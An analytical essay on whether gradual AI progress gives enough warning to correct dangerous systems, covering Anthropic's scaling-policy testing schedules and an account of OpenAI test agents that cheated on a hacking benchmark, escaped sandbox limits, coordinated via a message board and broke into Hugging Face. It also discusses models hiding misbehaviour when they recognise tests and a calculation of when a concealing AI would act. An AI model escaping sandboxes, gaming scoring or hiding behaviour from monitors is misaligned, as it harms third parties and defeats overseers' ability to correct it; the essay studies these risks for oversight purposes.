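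According to the reply to MacAskill, the book argues that present alignment work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that when researchers may have help from AI systems close to human level and may gain time by keeping those systems under control. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence would be easier to justify if a sudden jump made all earlier experience useless. If progress is gradual, they need to show that the problem is too hard to solve even with years of practice on weaker systems. Collier thinks people might succeed under those conditions, but she doesn't claim that gradual progress makes success certain.

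## How much warning time does a smooth curve give?

If AI progresses gradually, people can practise on weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrive. How long they have depends on how far apart the precursor and the danger are, and on how fast models cross that gap. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the warning time is

$$W = T \times \log_2\frac{D}{P}$$

Here *T* is the doubling time, *P* is the capability level at which somebody could first recognise the precursor, and *D* is the level at which it is too late to correct the danger. The logarithm is the number of doublings between *P* and *D*.

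Suppose testers could recognise a precursor of large cyberattacks once models complete 8-hour hacking tasks half the time, and correction becomes impossible at 64 hours. That is an eightfold gap, or three doublings. Estimates of the doubling time on METR's chart include 207 days for the older trend, 89 days since 2024, and several of about four months. Suppose also that people need three months to notice the precursor, three to agree on what it means and six to put a fix in place:

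| Doubling time | Warning time | Left after a 12-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 20 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | nothing |
| 89 days | 9 months | 3 months too late |

The curve is equally smooth in all three rows. Yudkowsky doubts that people would respond quickly even to an obvious warning. In his debate with Christiano, he cited Covid-19, when American drug regulators kept to their usual slow pace (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

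Nobody knows *P* or *D* precisely, but a factor-of-two error in either changes the warning time by only one doubling time. For example, if correction stays possible until 128 hours, people gain three to seven months of warning. A factor-of-two error in the doubling time itself halves or doubles the whole warning time.

The pace can also change partway through. If the first doubling takes 207 days and the next two take 89 days each, the warning time is about 13 months instead of 20. When the pace changes, people think they have almost 14 months left, but they have less than six. They may spend much of that time working out whether the speed-up is real.

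When progress is accelerating, recognising a precursor one doubling earlier adds much more warning time than having the danger one doubling further away. In the debate, Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months and again after three more. If capability followed the same pattern, three doublings between the precursor and the danger would take 10.5 months. A fourth doubling before the danger would add only about three weeks, while recognising the precursor one doubling earlier would add a year. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since it implies unlimited growth within a year, but a few doublings would be enough to use up the warning time.

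### How often should developers test?

People can't respond to a precursor until a test reveals it, so they lose part of the warning time waiting for the next test. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive justified testing at regular intervals by saying that the general trend of improvement was predictable, but that it was very difficult to predict when AI would acquire specific skills, including dangerous ones (Amodei, 2023). He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might have a rocket boost.

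In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment on catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the compute needed to train an equally good model without better methods. For example, doubling both the compute and the efficiency of the methods counts as a fourfold increase. Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as loss, so its testing schedule relied on the scaling curve.

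The three-month limit was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Amodei said available computation was growing eightfold a year, or only about 1.7-fold in three months, so the fourfold rule mattered mostly when a developer greatly increased the computation used in a single training run.

Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so it aimed to design tests that a model would fail at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. In the worst case, a model barely passes one test and is not tested again until its effective compute has grown fourfold, which is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic expected this margin to let training continue safely while the testers worked.

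How long that takes depends on the size of the run. Suppose the last model just passed, and the next one will use 16 times as much compute, spread evenly over three months. The new model reaches four times the old compute after 23 days and six times after 34. If effective compute grows in step with actual compute, the testers have 11 days to get a result before the model becomes dangerous. A sixteenfold increase is unusually large, but the example shows that a buffer measured in compute can be very short in calendar time.

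Anthropic promised to pause training if a test revealed the warning signs and the required security measures were not ready. The scheme also assumes that the dangerous ability grows gradually enough for a test to detect it early. If an ability went from undetectable to dangerous within one fourfold increase, no test would take place between those two points.

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold rule but raised the time limit from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late, and says the longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability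 improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. Anthropic thus used smooth scaling as a reason to accept a less certain safety margin.

The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new schedule weaker than the original. Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a model needed a full assessment, and the post argued for a full assessment at least every six months. Even if Anthropic followed that six-month schedule, the wait and about a month of testing could use up seven of the nine months in the fastest row of the table above.

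Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, has no compute multiple at all:

| Version | When Anthropic must assess its models | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods | No fixed size |
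| 3.4 (July 2026) | In a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | None stated |

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly.

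A fixed calendar interval covers more progress when progress speeds up. The 2026 policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year at the normal pace and 81-fold at double the pace. Six months then covers a threefold increase at the normal pace but a ninefold increase at double the pace, which is more than the old buffer. Under the fourfold rule, the gap between tests would have shrunk automatically from about eight months to four. This is a practical concern because METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, although Anthropic can test its models more often than it publishes reports.

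### Smooth ability, sudden consequences

Counting doublings can also mislead if harm doesn't grow in step with ability. Imagine that a bank's security stops every attacker with a skill below 100. Models with skills of 90 and 99 steal nothing, but one with 101 might empty every account. The bank's losses would jump even though skill rose smoothly from one model to the next. Testers who measured skill would have seen it approaching 100, but they would also have needed to know that the bank's security stopped working there.

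Yudkowsky argues that people can nearly always find a precursor to a development afterwards, but that the precursor may not have given them useful warning. His example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. He accepts that an almost-critical reactor existed beforehand, but says it existed only an hour earlier.

His main example for AI is concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want them to notice. An AI that is very certain of hiding everything can act. A simple calculation shows why the change could be sudden. Suppose an AI gains *G* if it succeeds, loses *L* if its operators catch it, and has a probability *p* of escaping notice. Acting is worthwhile only if

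$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If getting caught is 19 times as bad for an AI as succeeding is good, the AI gains from misbehaving only when its chance of going undetected is above 95%. It behaves well at 94% and misbehaves at 96%, although its ability to hide has barely changed.

Yudkowsky also expects no warning from the economy. He thinks world output may keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. Regulations and slow institutions hold back the economic effects of better technology. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when design is no longer the main obstacle. A superintelligent AI could bypass those institutions.

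This is a good reason not to rely on economic growth as a warning sign, but there could still be others. AI systems' scores on tests of hacking and research ability can rise for years while world output stays on trend.

### Is there only one attempt?

The threshold argument supports Max Harms's claim that people get only one attempt at aligning an AI that could take over the world, even if progress is gradual. Engineers usually improve a safeguard by watching it fail and trying again. But a full test of a safeguard against takeover requires an AI that could take over, and if the safeguard fails, people may not get another try. Tests on earlier models are not a full substitute, since those models might have behaved well only because they had no chance of taking over.

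Testers can partly rehearse an escape by giving a weaker model a fake opportunity and seeing whether it takes it, provided the model doesn't realise the opportunity is fake. A model might also overestimate its chances and make a real attempt. If it thinks it has a 96% chance of going unnoticed when the true figure is 30%, it will probably be caught, and people will learn what it was trying to do. Such mistakes should become rarer as models get better at judging their own abilities, so people would have to take the early ones seriously.

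Christiano responds to the threshold argument by saying that another developer will already have trained a slightly weaker AI. If a certain sum is enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would probably have been enough to train one that could radically transform the world, and its owners would have made enormous profits in the meantime. People would therefore see large effects before an AI could take over.

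Harm can also rise gradually when many targets have different thresholds. Suppose an AI needs a time horizon of 8 hours to break into the least defended of 1,000 companies and 64 hours to break into the best defended. If the companies are spread evenly over those three doublings and each doubling takes four months, AI becomes able to break into about 80 more companies each month for a year. Each company suffers a sudden loss, but the others have time to prepare after the first break-ins.

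Yudkowsky answers that the operators of the weaker system may not reveal what it can do, because doing so would attract unwelcome attention without letting them prevent a disaster. Even if one group sees the danger and stops, he expects another to go ahead. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of stopping when they see a precursor, the chance that all five stop is 59%.

Christiano's reply is strongest for harms with many separate victims, such as fraud and break-ins, because people can learn from the first cases. It is weaker for a takeover by a single AI. Competitors with similar systems might reveal some of the precursors, but a takeover could also start with one of their systems.

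### What can hide a precursor?

A precursor gives no useful warning if the tests can't measure it. Claude Opus 4.6 was so close to the limit of METR's tests that its time horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In the hacking example, where the precursor appears at 8 hours and the danger at 64, a model with that range might not have shown the precursor yet, or it might already be too dangerous to correct.

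Anthropic had a similar problem with the same model. In February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Harder tests can help, but they take longer to make because people have to do each task to find out how long it takes. If ten people each try a 64-hour task, that takes 640 hours, or 16 working weeks for one person. The human work doubles each time the task length doubles.

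A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that a future misaligned model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities. By July 2026, Anthropic would not guarantee that it could keep making a strong case against sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". That statement describes a possibility and doesn't measure how often models do this, but even imperfect recognition could hide a lot.

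Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. Testers then run 100 independent tests:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour rate in tests | Chance of seeing any misbehaviour in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 99% |
| 90% | 1% | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% |

If newer models behave just as badly but gradually get better at recognising tests, their measured misbehaviour will fall smoothly, and people may conclude that alignment is improving. Yudkowsky predicted a similar mistake, expecting that when an AI first started avoiding things its operators would object to, they would be pleased that it knew what not to do.

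Finally, a developer may use a model internally before anyone outside can examine it, as Anthropic has done with its unreleased models. If a precursor appears in an internal model and the public learns of it four months later, everyone outside the company gets eight months of warning instead of 12.

Anthropic's 30-day rule limits this delay, but the 30 days start only when the company itself determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. The danger may also begin inside the company. Anthropic's 2026 policy says that in the near term, the risk of sabotage applies most to AI systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because those systems could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. If a system did this before release, the public would have no warning time.

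## Have visible precursors led to correction?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The break-in tests the last three premises of the argument for warning time. Weaker signs came first, people at OpenAI saw some of them, and the company has since had time to respond.

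### Two months of signs

OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, so it gave them a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym and left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker forms of the same conduct had appeared two months earlier, while the company was training this model and others:

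| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the store as a message board, and some of the internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the store |
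| 5–8 July | OpenAI's security staff close one known route, remove exposed credentials and rebuild the store |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |

If the first note counts as a recognisable precursor, OpenAI had 60 days' warning before agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. If only the internet access counts, it had 46 days.

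One team saw the signs about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They repaired the store and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing several warnings and failing to act on them. So premise 4, that somebody observes the intermediate systems, was true, but the observation did little good because it didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

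Hugging Face, the victim, also caught the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be too generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Catching a failure that nobody had yet seen would be stronger evidence that monitoring works.

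### Why the agents kept going

The set had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They had also read online that the scoring checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept hacking to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring had no such check, and the extra hacking gained them nothing.

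For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, some agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

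OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools had become more common as training went on. Training had then reinforced the probing. Contact between agents that were supposed to work separately had also increased. Both trends were rising curves of the kind people hope will give warning, but OpenAI plotted them only after the break-in.

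### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI locked away the research model, isolated its test computers more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also changing its training to reward models for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

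These steps came within about five weeks of OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. In later tests, models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Even that reduction may not be enough if agents can recruit each other. If 600 of 1,200 agents would misbehave without protection, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six, and in July one agent's discovery could spread to the others through the message board.

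### Related cases at other developers

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

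Two weeks after the July disclosure, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. The classifier is a filter that screens what a model is asked or writes. A safeguard can therefore stop working for most of a year without a visible incident to prompt a correction.

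Meta's nearest case is a delayed release. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from misaligned agents inside the four companies. The assessment window closed on 16 March, eight weeks before the first note in OpenAI's software store. The companies therefore knew about this general kind of danger beforehand, but the late-May observation still didn't reach the right people.

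### Slowing down

Developers can respond to a fault by repairing it, which makes the current system safer, or by slowing development, which gives people more time before the next one. OpenAI did some of both. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external hacking tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

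Pauses this short are useful mainly for fixing problems, since they hardly slow progress. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that stops completely for two weeks ends up with about 8% less capability than it would have had.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed this to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

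A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of a precursor. But shelving a release protects the public only from what customers might do with the model, and the July agents did their damage during a test, before any release.

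According to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter when it appeared on 28 July. The signatories asked the US for a way to control the pace of AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", ETV Bharat reported. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the slowdown, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

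Yet in October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. A company can sincerely want a slowdown and still speed up if it expects that its competitors wouldn't slow down too.

### Promises and binding rules

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that would rather not comply can break it and risk only its reputation.

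Congress had been considering firmer legislation. Senator Amy Klobuchar said in July that she and the Senate leader, John Thune, would advance an AI bill immediately after the August recess. Their earlier bill, from 2023, relied partly on companies certifying themselves. A similar approach would not have solved the problem at OpenAI, where one part of the company didn't know what another part had seen.

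The main change since October has been in what outsiders can examine. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future now that it has a new policy on independent evaluators. Anthropic gave METR far more access for its larger assessment in November, though the public version is heavily redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

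### A dropped pledge

Five months before the break-in, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to respond. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

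If developers pause only when they have a significant lead, a pause is least likely when several of them are close together, which is also when a race is most intense. For example, if three companies are within a month of each other and all follow this rule, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three see the same precursor.

Anthropic still paused some of its work in August, after the change, but those pauses covered particular tests and training environments, lasted a few weeks and followed failures that were already public. The old pledge would have applied before any harm, and outsiders could have held the company to it.

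### A disputed threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez explains that the company would reach this threshold when AI let it make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that the speed-up was below a factor of two.

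The private version of that report expressed less certainty. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. If that figure had a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

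In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further, saying that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold by the time of the assessment.

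METR had objected to Anthropic's reasoning on this subject once before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February edition of the report, in which Anthropic put the risk from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low". METR did not think the company had adequately supported that conclusion.

An early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, which makes the dispute less alarming. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in July while the risk was still low, it had time to put the planned safeguards in place. But the public learned of the possible crossing 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven months. Anthropic plans to describe where it stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures, in its promised report.

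### Will the repairs work on stronger systems?

The case for optimism is that people learned about a serious failure before it did much harm. OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data or its products, and Hugging Face lost only limited private data. The agents were clumsy, crashing the software they depended on, getting in each other's way and openly writing down what they were doing. OpenAI then found the causes and changed its methods within weeks. Supporters of iterative deployment hope to learn from weaker systems in this way, although this lesson came from a private test.

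Detection seems to have improved too. OpenAI took ten weeks to respond fully after the first note in May, but it stopped the training run and made the problem public within about five days of the incident on 20 September.

The same incident is evidence that the repairs did not prevent a similar failure. OpenAI had restricted internet access after July, but in September another agent got around a restriction. The first repair had failed sooner, with the agents back online the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the store. Both repairs closed particular routes, so a persistent agent could look for another.

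OpenAI's changes to training are meant to reduce the persistence itself. In August the company said it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next models. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay within its scope, which would be strong evidence against those methods if the model had received all of the new training. OpenAI's August account doesn't establish that it had.

Premise 5 requires the failures of weaker systems to resemble those of stronger ones, and some of them do. OpenAI compares the July cheating to the behavior of a well-known agent from about a decade ago, which was supposed to finish a boat race but learned to circle and hit the same targets for points. Both agents pursued a score instead of the purpose behind it. Researchers therefore had years of relevant practice with weak versions of this failure and still had not eliminated it, so resemblance doesn't guarantee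 that practice will lead to a solution.

In the July failure, the agents also divided up the work, traded help and took on each other's goals, none of which had a counterpart in the boat race. OpenAI thinks their unauthorised contact grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. If so, the useful new ability to cooperate also created a new way to fail, which tests of one agent at a time would not have revealed.

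The new monitors also depend on present models writing out much of their reasoning. In July, agents wrote that what they were doing was arguably unauthorised and then did it anyway. A monitor can catch that easily, but it would be much less useful against a model that planned the same thing without writing it down.

Cotra, who was also one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the break-in was a major warning shot and might be the last. One reader suggested a simpler explanation for the agents' conduct, that they were trying very hard to finish a task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. If so, the pressure to misbehave would exist in any model that pursues difficult tasks hard enough, including stronger models.

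METR wants independent investigators to look into the causes of each serious incident. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October, so by the time investigators understood one model's failure, its developer might already be using a stronger one.
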